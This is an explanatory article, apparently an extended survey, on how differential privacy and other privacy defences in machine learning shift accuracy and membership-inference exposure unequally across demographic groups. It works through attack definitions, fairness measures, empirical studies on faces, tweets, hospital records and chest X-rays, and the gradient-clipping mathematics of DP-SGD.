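# How privacy defences in machine learning affect demographic groups unequally

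## What do privacy defences protect against, and how is a gap between groups measured?

A machine learning model is a program that learns statistical patterns from examples, often records about people such as hospital stays, census returns or photographs of faces. The trained model can leak information about those people, even to someone who can only send it inputs and read its answers. Developers can defend against such leaks, but the stronger defences make the model less accurate. The loss of accuracy and the gain in privacy can both differ between groups, such as women and men or Black and white people. Researchers began studying these differences around 2019. Their findings are less contradictory than they look, because different papers measure different gaps. The same defence may widen the gap in accuracy between two groups while narrowing the gap in how much the model leaks about them.

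### Why models leak

The most common cause is overfitting, which means that a model does markedly better on the examples it learned from than on new examples from the same population. Anyone who can check how well the model does on a particular record then has a clue to whether that record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which started this line of research, based its attack on that difference and noted that overfitting was a common cause of it but not the only one.

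Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that overfitting is enough for a model to leak which records it was trained on. They analysed a simple attack that labels a record as training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. The attack's advantage is the share of training records it flags minus the share of other records it flags by mistake, and this equals the model's accuracy on training data minus its accuracy on new data. If a model is right on 95% of its training records and 80% of new ones, the attack has an advantage of 15 percentage points. They also proved that leakage can occur without overfitting, though that proof relies on a training algorithm that someone has rigged to reveal the training records to a cooperating attacker.

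Honest training can leak without much overfitting too, for a small share of records. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, looked at which records stay exposed in models that generalise well, and found that they were often outliers within their class: noisy, or hard to classify. The usual explanation is memorisation, which Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined precisely. For a training algorithm 𝒜, a dataset S and its i-th example, with features x and label y:

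mem(𝒜, S, i) = Pr[a model trained on S answers y for x] − Pr[a model trained on S without example i answers y for x]

Feldman measures memorisation by how much including an example in the training data raises the probability that the model predicts its label correctly. The label counts as memorised when this increase exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

Feldman argues more broadly that accurate learning often requires memorisation. Suppose the data come from a few common subpopulations and a long tail of rare ones, some of which contribute exactly one example to the dataset. The algorithm cannot tell whether such an example comes from a subpopulation that will appear again or is a freak case that never will, so it has to memorise both kinds to do well on the subpopulations that reappear. In Feldman's calculation for a standard long-tailed distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000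 samples, about 17% of the samples appear only once, and an algorithm that does not fit them ends up roughly 7% worse than the best achievable error. It is less certain how well such models describe ordinary datasets, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this literature, calls the generalisability of the theoretical settings unclear. If the argument does carry over, a defence that limits memorisation will tend to reduce accuracy more for rare kinds of people than for common ones.

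### What an attacker sees and guesses

A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell whether a given person's record was in a model's training data. Yeom and colleagues describe it as a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker can query the model, knows the size of the training set and the general make-up of the population, and has to say which way the coin fell. Guessing blindly succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage rescales success to start from zero:

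advantage = 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1

An attack that is right 64% of the time has an advantage of 0.28.

If all the training data come from people with HIV or cancer, learning that someone is in the dataset reveals their diagnosis. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, accept this example but doubt that real attacks can reveal this much. They require an attack to work on an accurate model that does not overfit, using reasonable resources, and 95% of the people it flags must be members when only one candidate in ten is. The last condition is hard to meet, since an attack that flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members would be right about only 53% of the people it flags. None of the attacks they reviewed met all the conditions, and they conclude that developers who measure privacy by attack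 success overestimate the risk and sacrifice accuracy for unnecessary protection.

The argument is weaker when applied to groups, though it rightly cautions against reading too much into an attack that does only slightly better than chance. In *Understanding Disparate Effects of Membership Inference Attacks and Their Countermeasures*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2022) attacked a model that predicts income from US census data. The attack was right 54.1% of the time overall, but 69.8% of the time in a subgroup of 495 people defined by race and income label. The model was 7.9 points more accurate on its training data than on new data, within the ten points that Jebreel and colleagues allow for a model that does not overfit. The overall figure does not show the subgroup's higher rate, though even 69.8% is far from certainty about any one person.

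In an attribute inference attack, an attacker uses a model to try to recover a hidden attribute of a person, such as marital status. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, 2025) studies a version in which the attacker knows the rest of the person's record and the hidden attribute's possible values, and compares the model's answers under each one. This works best when the hidden attribute is strongly correlated with what the model predicts. If married people in the training data mostly have high incomes, the model's confidence in a high income will tend to rise when the attacker fills in "married".

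An attack that correctly infers a person's attribute may not show that the model leaked anything about that person. An attacker with some census data could guess marital status from age and income without access to the model, which statisticians call imputation. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared the two and found that attackers who could only query a model rarely learned anything they could not have learned without it. Attackers who could inspect its internals sometimes did, mainly when they had little data of their own. In a test on hospital records, each attacker picked the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. With 50 background records, 24% of the patients picked by imputation were Hispanic, compared with 50% of those picked by the attack on the model's internals. With 5,000 background records, the figures were 62% and 64%.

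There are two ways to score attribute inference, and they can give different results for the same model. Yeom and colleagues count only how much more successful the attack is on people in the training data than on people outside it. Jayaraman and Evans count what the attacker gains from having the model, whether or not the victim contributed a record. The difference matters for defences because hiding any one person's contribution does not hide a pattern that holds across the whole population. In Jayaraman and Evans's experiments, neither differentially private training nor removing vulnerable records stopped the inferences that came from such a pattern.

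### Three families of defence

Regularisation changes training to reduce overfitting, which also reduces some leakage. Weight penalties discourage large parameter values, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and early stopping ends training before the model fits its examples too closely. These methods often improve a model even when privacy is not a concern, but they provide no privacy guarantee.

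Differential privacy (DP) guarantees that adding or removing one record barely changes the distribution of the output. Developers usually achieve it by adding random noise, and they can choose how strong the guarantee is.

Output perturbation adds noise to what the developer releases, which may be the trained parameters, the confidence scores that accompany each prediction, the votes of several models, or published statistics. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) describes two examples. MemGuard perturbs the confidence scores to mislead an attacker, and HAMP makes them uniformly low while keeping the predicted label. Output perturbation can also satisfy differential privacy if the noise is of the right kind and size, so these families of defence overlap. MemGuard does not guarantee differential privacy. PATE does, by having many "teacher" models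 vote on the labels for a "student" model's training data and adding noise to the vote counts.

Khalil and colleagues ran several defences on the same task, classifying shoppers by their purchases, and measured test accuracy and the advantage of a membership attack.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 13.9% |
| Early stopping | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| Moderate weight penalty | 88.4% | 4.9% |
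| Strong weight penalty | 76.2% | 1.7% |
| Differential privacy (ε = 2.38) | 61.2% | 0.7% |

Mild regularisation raised accuracy here. Differential privacy almost stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by 26 points. Label smoothing, which people sometimes recommend as a defence, raised the attacker's advantage to 16.4%. These figures are all averages over everyone in the data.

### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

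Picture two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains your record. Run the same randomised training procedure on both. If every possible result is almost as likely with your record as without it, nobody who studies the result can learn much about whether you took part. The formal version, as Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, give it, says that a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible outputs,

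Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. One record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. The number δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. Abadi and colleagues recommend keeping it below one divided by the number of records.

Yeom and colleagues proved that when δ is zero, no membership attack can have an advantage greater than e^ε − 1. This limit is about 0.105 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.7 it exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage, so it no longer rules anything out. Experiments nevertheless use much larger values of ε. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), for example, aimed for an ε below 10 in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. Measured attacks usually do far worse than the theory permits, as with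 the 0.7% in the table above, so researchers run attacks as well as calculating ε. A failed attack is weaker evidence of privacy than a proof, because a better attack might succeed.

Differential privacy limits the exposure of every record by the same ε, but groups can still differ in how exposed they are within that limit. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, explain that differential privacy bounds everyone's vulnerability to membership inference, which limits the difference between groups but does not remove it. When the US standards agency NIST published its guidelines on differential privacy in 2025, Gary Howarth, a scientist at the agency, said, "Small groups in the data of any sort tend to stand out more". Such groups may therefore need more noise.

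DP-SGD is the standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy. Ordinary training, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which a change to the parameters would increase the error fastest), moves the parameters a little the other way, and repeats. Abadi and colleagues changed what happens inside each round:

1. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
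2. Clip it. If the gradient is longer than a fixed clipping bound C, shrink it to length C; otherwise leave it alone. As a formula, clip(gᵢ) = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C), where ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length.
3. Sum the clipped gradients.
4. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size L and update the parameters with the result, using a step size η.

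Written in one line, with θ for the parameters:

θ_new = θ − η × (1/L) × [Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise]

With a clipping threshold of C = 1, a gradient of length 4 is scaled down to length 1, and a gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged. Clipping limits how much any one example can contribute, and adding noise in proportion to that limit hides whether the example contributed at all. Both steps affect some groups more severely than others, mainly those whose examples produce large gradients.

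Every round uses up some of the privacy budget, so the method has to track the total privacy loss. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which proves a tighter upper bound on that total. For the same training run of 10,000 rounds that each sample 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, it gives a total ε of about 1.26, where the best earlier method gave 9.34.

Abadi and colleagues explain that nobody has a useful, tight estimate of how far one record can move a neural network's finished parameters. Training normally and adding noise once to those parameters would be simpler, but without such an estimate the noise would have to be large enough for the worst case, which would ruin the model.

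The clipping bound, C, is hard to choose. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) explains that noise grows with C, so too high a bound lets noise overwhelm the signal, while too low a bound distorts a large share of the gradients. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that the noise level, learning rate and batch size also strongly affect results. Two studies that both report "DP-SGD at ε = 3" may therefore have trained quite different models.

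### Four measures

For two groups, A and B, acc(A) is the model's accuracy on group A without the defence and acc′(A) is its accuracy with it. Similarly, att(A) and att′(A) are an attack's success on group A without and with the defence. The same notation applies to group B.

- Accuracy gap, the difference in model accuracy between groups: |acc(A) − acc(B)|
- Privacy cost, the accuracy that a group loses when a developer applies a defence: acc(A) − acc′(A) for group A
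- Leakage gap, the difference in an attack's success between groups: |att(A) − att(B)|
- Protection gap, the difference between groups in how far a defence lowers an attack's success: |[att(A) − att′(A)] − [att(B) − att′(B)]|

The accuracy gap and the leakage gap can each be measured before and after the defence is applied, and the change in each gap is usually of most interest. Privacy cost and the protection gap already include this before-and-after comparison.

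Zhong and colleagues call the leakage gap "privacy-leakage disparity" and a protection gap "defense unfairness". They measure leakage as the share of correct membership guesses in each group, and compare only people who share a label, such as women with high incomes and men with high incomes. *Privacy for All* (2020) had earlier proposed "vulnerability disparity", adapted from a fairness criterion called equal opportunity. Kabir and colleagues use the same kind of difference for attribute inference, and call an attack disparate when its success rates on two separate groups differ by more than a threshold. They write the threshold as ε, but it is unrelated to the privacy budget. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) found that different attacks identify different members, so a leakage gap also depends on the attack used to measure it.

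These papers also often use two criteria from the wider study of fairness. Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires a model to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group. Equalised odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. A model can have an accuracy gap of zero and fail both, for example if its errors are mostly false positives in one group and mostly false negatives in the other. Some papers shorten demographic parity to DP, which is confusing because DP also stands for differential privacy.

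### An invented example

The numbers below are made up. A hospital trains a model on patients from two groups of equal size, then trains it again with a privacy defence, and tests both versions with the same membership attack.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 64% | 58% | 6 points (leakage gap) |
| Attack success, with defence | 60% | 51% | 9 points (leakage gap) |
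| Fall in attack success | 4 points | 7 points | 3 points (protection gap) |
| Accuracy, no defence | 79% | 82% | 3 points (accuracy gap) |
| Accuracy, with defence | 70% | 80% | 10 points (accuracy gap) |
| Privacy cost | 9 points | 2 points | 7 points |

On average, the hospital has made an ordinary trade-off, with attack success falling from 61% to 55.5% and accuracy from 80.5% to 75%. Both groups are safer than before, but group A, which was more exposed to begin with, loses 9 points of accuracy for a 4-point drop in attack success, while group B loses 2 points for a 7-point drop. Both the leakage gap and the accuracy gap have widened.

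A defence can narrow the leakage gap while widening the accuracy gap. If the defence had reduced attack success on group A to 53% instead of 60%, the leakage gap would have narrowed from 6 points to 2, while the accuracy gap would still have grown from 3 to 10. Whether the defence made the groups more equal would then depend on which gap was measured.

The altered example also has a protection gap. Attack success falls by 11 points for group A and by 7 for group B, a difference of 4, which is exactly how much the leakage gap shrank. This is no coincidence. As long as A remains the more exposed group,

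leakage gap after = leakage gap before − (A's protection − B's protection)

Equal protection would have left the gap at 6 points. The gap can narrow only if the group that leaked more also gains more from the defence, so a narrowing leakage gap always implies a protection gap. This means that when two groups start out unequally exposed, no defence can both protect them equally and leave them equally exposed. A protection gap can also widen the leakage gap, as it did in the original numbers, where it favoured group B. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the defences tended to protect minority subgroups more, which reduced the disparity in leakage. They describe this result as unfair protection that mitigates unfair exposure.

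Part of this is unavoidable, because an attack that has learned nothing is still right half the time in a balanced test like this one. Attack accuracy can therefore fall by 14 points for group A but only 8 for group B before it reaches the level of guessing. A defence that reduces the attack to guessing in both groups will close the leakage gap, whatever it does to the model's accuracy for each group.

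## Which groups lose accuracy under differentially private training?

Differentially private training usually makes a model less accurate for everyone. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran the first experiments to compare groups in 2019, and found that accuracy fell most for small groups and for those on which the ordinary model already performed poorly. Later results from patient data are less consistent. In chest X-ray models tested in 2026, the gap between age groups widened in some cases and narrowed in others. The models usually performed worst on the oldest patients, who were a large group in most of the datasets.

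### Faces, tweets and Reddit posts

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov took a network pre-trained on public photographs and trained it further to classify faces by gender, using 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. They trained one version normally and another with DP-SGD, aiming for an ε below 10. The normally trained model was already less accurate on darker-skinned faces, and DP-SGD widened the gap by reducing accuracy more for those faces than for lighter-skinned ones.

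The design leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. The 5,000 test images had the same mix as the training set, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned faces, and an accuracy of 80% on that few images would have a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. The two groups' images also came from different photo collections, so differences between the collections may account for part of the gap.

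The age experiment avoids the second problem, because all 60,000 images came from one collection. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models to estimate age and measured accuracy in 72 subgroups, one for each combination of age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate for the smaller subgroups. The subgroups with the lowest accuracy under ordinary training also lost the most accuracy under private training, a pattern they describe as "the poor become poorer". Size does not fully explain the losses. When they classified wildlife photographs at ε = 4.67, most of the rarer classes suffered, but reptiles, which were also fairly rare, did not.

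"Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy" (Bagdasaryan et al., 2019) describes models trained to label tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. All the models classified the Standard American English tweets almost perfectly. On the African-American English tweets, the differentially private models (ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99) lost much more accuracy than the model trained without differential privacy.

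This is a weaker test of dialect than it sounds. Private training on the original tweets had not matched ordinary training after two days, so the team made the task easier by adding an emoji to each tweet with 90% probability. The emoji depended on both the dialect and the correct label, so a model could do well on most African-American English tweets by learning which labels a couple of emojis indicated. The experiment mainly measures how well private training learns a signal that appears in few examples, which matters for minorities, rather than how well it learns their dialect.

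The last of these experiments used federated learning, in which many users train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a server. The task was to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. Privacy lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 18.3% of words predicted correctly by the ordinary model to just over 18% by the private ones. However, predictions got worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and stayed about the same for those with large vocabularies. They got much better for users with very small vocabularies, who mostly posted emojis and symbols, because the team had replaced these with a single placeholder that was easy to predict. The value of ε in this experiment was above the target of 10. The experiment grouped users by vocabulary size and did not connect these groups to age, sex or race.

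The most precise figures in the 2019 paper come from handwritten digits, not people. After the team cut the training images of 8s to 500, the private model correctly classified 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s. Such artificial classes are useful for working out why the gap appears, but they cannot show how large it is for real groups.

### Hospital records

In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues expected private training to harm minority patients in the same way. They used records of 21,877 intensive care stays, including 1,679 by Black patients and more than 14,500 by white patients. Their models predicted whether a patient would die in intensive care, stay longer than three days, or need drugs to raise blood pressure.

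The performance measure is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Medical studies often use AUROC instead of accuracy because a model can be highly accurate about a rare outcome by always predicting that it will not happen. These results are for logistic regression, the simplest model tested. A positive gap means the model worked better for white patients.

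| Prediction | ε | AUROC, without and with privacy | White–Black gap, without and with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 3.54 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.04 → −0.02 |
| Stay over three days | 3.54 | 0.69 → 0.60 | −0.003 → 0.001 |
| Blood pressure drugs | 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.77 | −0.007 → 0.002 |

No gap between groups widened under private training. But the private model predicted death too poorly to be useful, which left little room for it to work better for one group than another. Its rate of positive predictions was identical for Black and white patients to three decimal places, as it would be if the model gave every patient the same answer.

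The same thing happened when the team compared men and women in a set of 112,120 chest X-rays. AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.49 at ε = 0.84, slightly worse than guessing, and the small gap between the sexes shrank. The way the team trained the model probably contributed to the drop along with the privacy noise, because AUROC had already fallen to 0.51 at an ε of about 174,000, which is far too large to guarantee any privacy.

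Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that privacy still harmed Black patients in a way these gaps do not reveal. They estimated how much each training record raised or lowered the model's error on a particular test patient. Without privacy, the group whose records most reduced error for Black test patients was other Black patients, but with privacy it was white patients.

The evidence for this is weak. The average influence of Black patients' records on Black test patients fell from 0.44 to 0.12, where positive values are helpful, but individual values varied so widely (±2.19 and ±1.45) that the averages are hard to tell apart. The average for white patients' records fell even further, from 0.48 to −0.40. The analysis also covers only the logistic regression for predicting death, which had nearly stopped working. The analysis gives a reason to look beyond accuracy gaps when a private model performs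 badly, but it does not establish that Black patients received worse predictions.

### Chest X-rays in 2026

Few medical studies of differential privacy report results by group, according to a review that Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) cite in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*. Several of the studies that report them found wider gaps between groups. Their own experiments used 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets in four countries, making them much larger than the earlier ones, and most of their private models still worked.

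The task was to detect four conditions, such as pneumonia, and to identify X-rays with no finding. Before training on the private data, the researchers started one version of the network from random values and the others from earlier training on everyday images or on a separate set of chest X-rays. They then compared ordinary training with DP-SGD at ε ≤ 1 for men, women and three age bands.

The table gives AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the five datasets. The age gap is the difference in AUROC between the best and worst age bands. The worst group is whichever of the five groups had the lowest score, so it may change when differential privacy is added.

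| Starting point | Fall for all patients | Fall for worst group | Worst group's score with privacy | Age gap, without and with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.1 | 5.9 | 78.2 | 3.9 → 4.4 |
| Chest X-rays, learned privately | 7.3 | 9.3 | 69.7 | 6.1 → 7.2 |
| Everyday images without labels | 12.5 | 15.6 | 66.3 | 5.0 → 6.2 |
| Everyday images with labels | 17.8 | 17.7 | 61.3 | 6.6 → 6.2 |
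| Random values | 11.8 | 11.4 | 49.8 | 4.8 → 3.6 |

With the first three starting points, the worst group lost more than patients overall, and the age gap widened. With the other two, the worst group lost about as much as everyone else, and the gap narrowed. Models that started from random values had the narrowest gap, 3.6 points, but they scored between 46 and 54 for every group in every dataset. As in the hospital records, the gap was small because the models were close to guessing for everyone. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst group's score alongside the gap.

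The gap between men and women was small. At ε ≤ 1 it averaged 0.5 to 1.9 points, compared with 3.6 to 7.2 between age bands. One likely reason is that neither sex was rare. Men outnumbered women by less than two to one in every test set, whereas the 2019 experiments had 59 lighter-skinned faces for every darker-skinned one.

Differences between age groups are harder to explain by group size alone. Patients aged 70 or over were the worst-served age group in 20 of the 25 combinations of dataset and starting point, but they were often not the smallest.

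| Test set | Under 40 | 40 to 69 | 70 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKA-CXR (Germany) | 2,325 | 19,383 | 18,383 |
| CheXpert (US) | 4,391 | 16,421 | 8,509 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 3,612 | 10,788 | 7,503 |
| ChestX-ray14 (US) | 8,410 | 15,495 | 1,690 |
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 149 | 250 | 69 |

In three of the five test sets, patients over 70 outnumbered those under 40 by about two to one or more. The training data were probably similar, since the median age across the whole German dataset is 68. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD weakens learning most for small groups in which the conditions are unusually common or rare. Unusual prevalence fits the oldest patients better than small group size does, because in every dataset they were less likely than the youngest to have a clear X-ray (13% against 60% in PadChest). Their X-rays may simply be harder to read, with or without privacy.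 A group can also have the lowest accuracy under private training without having lost the most accuracy to it, since it may have started out behind.

The researchers trained each model only once, and DP-SGD adds random noise, so another run could give a somewhat different gap. The changes in the age gap are all 1.2 points or less, so the direction for any single starting point is uncertain. The Vietnamese dataset counts for a fifth of each average, but 84% of its test images have no recorded age, leaving 69 images for the oldest band. The privacy guarantee applies to each image, not each patient, so patients with several images have weaker protection than ε ≤ 1 implies. The German dataset has about 3.6 images per patient.

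Earlier work on chest X-rays is also mixed. *Private, fair and accurate* (2023) reports that in most cases private training did not amplify bias by age, sex or other illnesses, even with ε below 1. The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that private X-ray models fail older patients more than non-private models do. Checking is still justified, because the worst-affected group lost up to three points more than the average patient.

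### Speech and text

Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2024), in *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders*, trained a model on speech recordings from 1,979 German speakers and tested it on 860 others. The model classified speakers as healthy or as having dysarthria (poor control of the speech muscles), dysglossia (a physical defect in the speech organs), or a cleft lip and palate. At ε = 7.51, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 95.3%. The team set δ at 0.001, about twice the limit that Abadi and colleagues recommend for a dataset of this size.

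The training set had 937 female and 1,042 male speakers, and the team found no substantial discrimination between them for ε between 2 and 10. They did not claim the same for ε near 1, and they warned that differences between age groups needed more attention. The age groups varied much more in size, from 980 children under 15 to 96 adults aged 30 to 49.

But the age groups also differ in diagnosis. All the speakers under 30 in the breakdown by age were either healthy or had a cleft lip and palate, while all those aged 30 or over had dysarthria or dysglossia. If the private model does worse on older speakers, the cause could be their age, their small number or the difficulty of recognising their disorders, and these data cannot separate the three.

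For text and photographs, *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2022) agrees more closely with the 2019 results. Its experiments cover four tasks, including classifying blog posts and celebrity faces. Adding privacy widened the performance gaps between groups under ordinary training methods but narrowed them under group-robust training, which concentrates on whichever group the model currently performs worst on.

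That narrowing lowered overall performance. On the celebrity faces, both methods scored about 0.95 overall without privacy. At ε = 0.99, the ordinary method scored 0.932 and the group-robust method 0.873.

### Race

The 2026 X-ray experiments have no results by race because the image lists do not record it. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) does include race for chest X-rays, and reports larger gaps under privacy between racial groups and between the sexes, but smaller ones by age and type of insurance. In the hospital records, however, the white–Black gap did not widen, so the effect of privacy on racial gaps in medicine remains unsettled.

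Some figures by race in this literature come from hypothetical data. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, uses an example with 5,000 white and 500 Black people to illustrate how privacy might affect the accuracy of a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In the example, the Black group loses more than twice as much accuracy as the white group.

Watson also reproduces another team's real results from census income data. At ε = 0.1, a neural network's accuracy fell only from 84.14% to 84.03%. The demographic parity gap, which measures the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions rather than in accuracy, rose from 0.131 to 0.136, and Watson labels the private network "unfair". But the rise is well within the uncertainty of ±0.015 on the 0.131 figure, and the non-private network's gap was almost as large.

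## Why does private training cost some groups more than others?

DP-SGD limits how much any one record can change the model. This has little effect on a group with many similar members, because their small changes add up. But a model learns a rare or hard-to-classify group mainly through large changes from a few records, and clipping shrinks those changes while noise obscures them. Several papers derive parts of this explanation mathematically, mostly for models much simpler than the ones in use.

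### One batch, worked through

Suppose a batch contains 95 examples from a majority and 5 from a minority. The majority's gradients all have length 0.8 and point the same way. The minority's gradients have length 5 because the model makes larger errors on minority examples. They point at right angles to the majority's. The clipping bound is C = 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 in every direction.

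| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 95 | 5 |
| Length of each gradient | 0.8 | 5 |
| Total before clipping | 76 | 25 |
| Total after clipping | 76 | 5 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 19 | 1.25 |

Clipping removes four fifths of the minority group's total gradient and none of the majority's. The noise added afterwards is almost as large as what remains of the minority's gradient, but it barely changes the majority's.

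Raising the clipping bound C to 5 does not improve the minority's ratio of total gradient to noise. No gradient needs clipping at that bound, so the minority's total returns to 25, but the noise grows in proportion to C and reaches 20. The minority's ratio is still 1.25, while the majority's has fallen from 19 to 3.8. As long as clipping shortens every minority gradient, the minority's ratio is the number of minority examples divided by the noise multiplier σ, here 5/4.

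Noise partly cancels over many rounds. If the gradients stayed the same for 100 rounds, the signal would grow by a factor of 100 and the noise only by a factor of 10, giving signal-to-noise ratios of 190 and 12.5. But every round uses up some of the privacy budget, and training may have to stop before the model has learned the minority's pattern.

### The experiment with handwritten 8s

In their experiment with 500 training images of 8s instead of 5,851, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested clipping and noise separately. A batch of 256 images had only two or three 8s. The ordinary model classified 97% of 8s correctly. Clipping alone or noise alone reduced this to 93%, and using both, at ε = 6.23, reduced it to 77%. Accuracy on 2s, which had the usual number of examples, fell only from 99% to 98%.

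Clipping and adding noise each lowered accuracy on the 8s by 4 points when used alone, and by 20 points when used together. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that with noise alone, the gradients for 8s were long enough to stand out, and that with clipping alone, the shortened gradients could still change parts of the network that the other digits did not affect. They suggest that with both, the shortened gradients were about as small as the noise.

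The gradient lengths fit this account. In ordinary training, the average gradient length started at 12 for 8s and below 3 for the other digits, then fell below 1 for every digit within ten passes through the data. Under DP-SGD, the average for 8s before clipping reached 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes. The model still had a lot to learn about 8s, but clipping cut each example's contribution to a length of 1. Training for longer did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it, but at a higher ε.

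Other teams have repeated the experiment and also found that the 8s lose more accuracy than other digits, but the sizes of the effect differ greatly. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, private training lowered accuracy by 68 points on the 8s and by 7 on the well-represented digits. Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, measured losses of 58 points for 8s and 9 for 2s at ε = 5.90. The design also doesn't separate the effect of being rare from the effect of being hard to classify, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose the 8 as the digit the ordinary model missed most often.

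### Why the same noise hurts some groups more

Noise can affect groups unequally even without clipping, because predictions for some groups are more sensitive to small changes in the model. In the simplest case, a developer trains a model normally and then adds noise once to its finished parameters θ.

Training works by reducing the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. Let loss_a(θ) be the average loss for group a, and let ψ be the noise, drawn independently for each parameter with mean zero and variance s². If the noise is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

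loss_a(θ + ψ) ≈ loss_a(θ) + ψ·g_a + ½ ψᵀH_aψ

Here g_a is the gradient, or slope, of the group's loss. H_a is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how quickly that slope changes as the parameters move. If the loss is a valley with the trained model near the bottom, the Hessian describes how sharply the sides curve upwards. A sideways step of a given size raises the loss more in a narrow valley than in a wide one.

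The next step is to average over the noise. The slope term disappears, because the noise is as likely to push one way as the other. In the last term, the products of noise in two different parameters also average to zero, while the square of the noise in any one parameter averages s². That leaves only the diagonal of the Hessian, and the sum of the diagonal is the trace, Tr(H_a):

expected rise in loss_a ≈ (s²/2) × Tr(H_a)

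With s = 0.1, the same noise raises the loss by about 0.2 for a group with a trace of 40 and by about 1.0 for a group with a trace of 200.

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, turned this into a theorem about output perturbation. They measure a group's "excessive risk", which is its expected loss under the private model minus its loss under the ordinary one. This is much like privacy cost, but in units of loss instead of accuracy. The gap between group a's excessive risk and the whole population's is approximately

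(s²/2) × |Tr(H_a) − Tr(H)|

where H is the Hessian for everyone. The theorem assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. It also assumes training with a weight penalty of strength λ. The noise that privacy requires is then proportional to 2/(nλ) for n records, so doubling the data at the same ε cuts the gap to a quarter. Logistic regression meets these assumptions, but neural networks generally do not. When Tran and colleagues trained private logistic regressions at ε between 0.005 and 0.5, groups with larger traces tended to have larger excessive risk, and the link weakened as ε rose.

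For logistic regression, it is possible to say which people make the trace large. One person contributes

‖x‖² × (1 − Σ p_k²)

where ‖x‖ is the length of the person's list of features, treated as a vector, and p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. With two classes, the second factor is 0.5 when the model is completely unsure and about 0.02 when it is 99% sure. The same noise therefore raises the expected loss about 25 times more for the first person than for the second, if their features are equally large.

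This may help to explain why the groups with the lowest ordinary accuracy often lost the most in the 2019 experiments, since models tend to make less confident predictions about people they often misclassify. The formula does not include group size, so a small group can lose little to noise if its cases are clear-cut.

### Clipping and noise together

In DP-SGD the developer adds noise in every round, and clipping introduces a separate error. Tran and colleagues compared one private round with one ordinary round and found two additions to group a's expected loss:

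clipping term ≈ η × g_a·(g − ḡ) + a curvature term proportional to η²

noise term ≈ ½ × (ησC/L)² × Tr(H_a)

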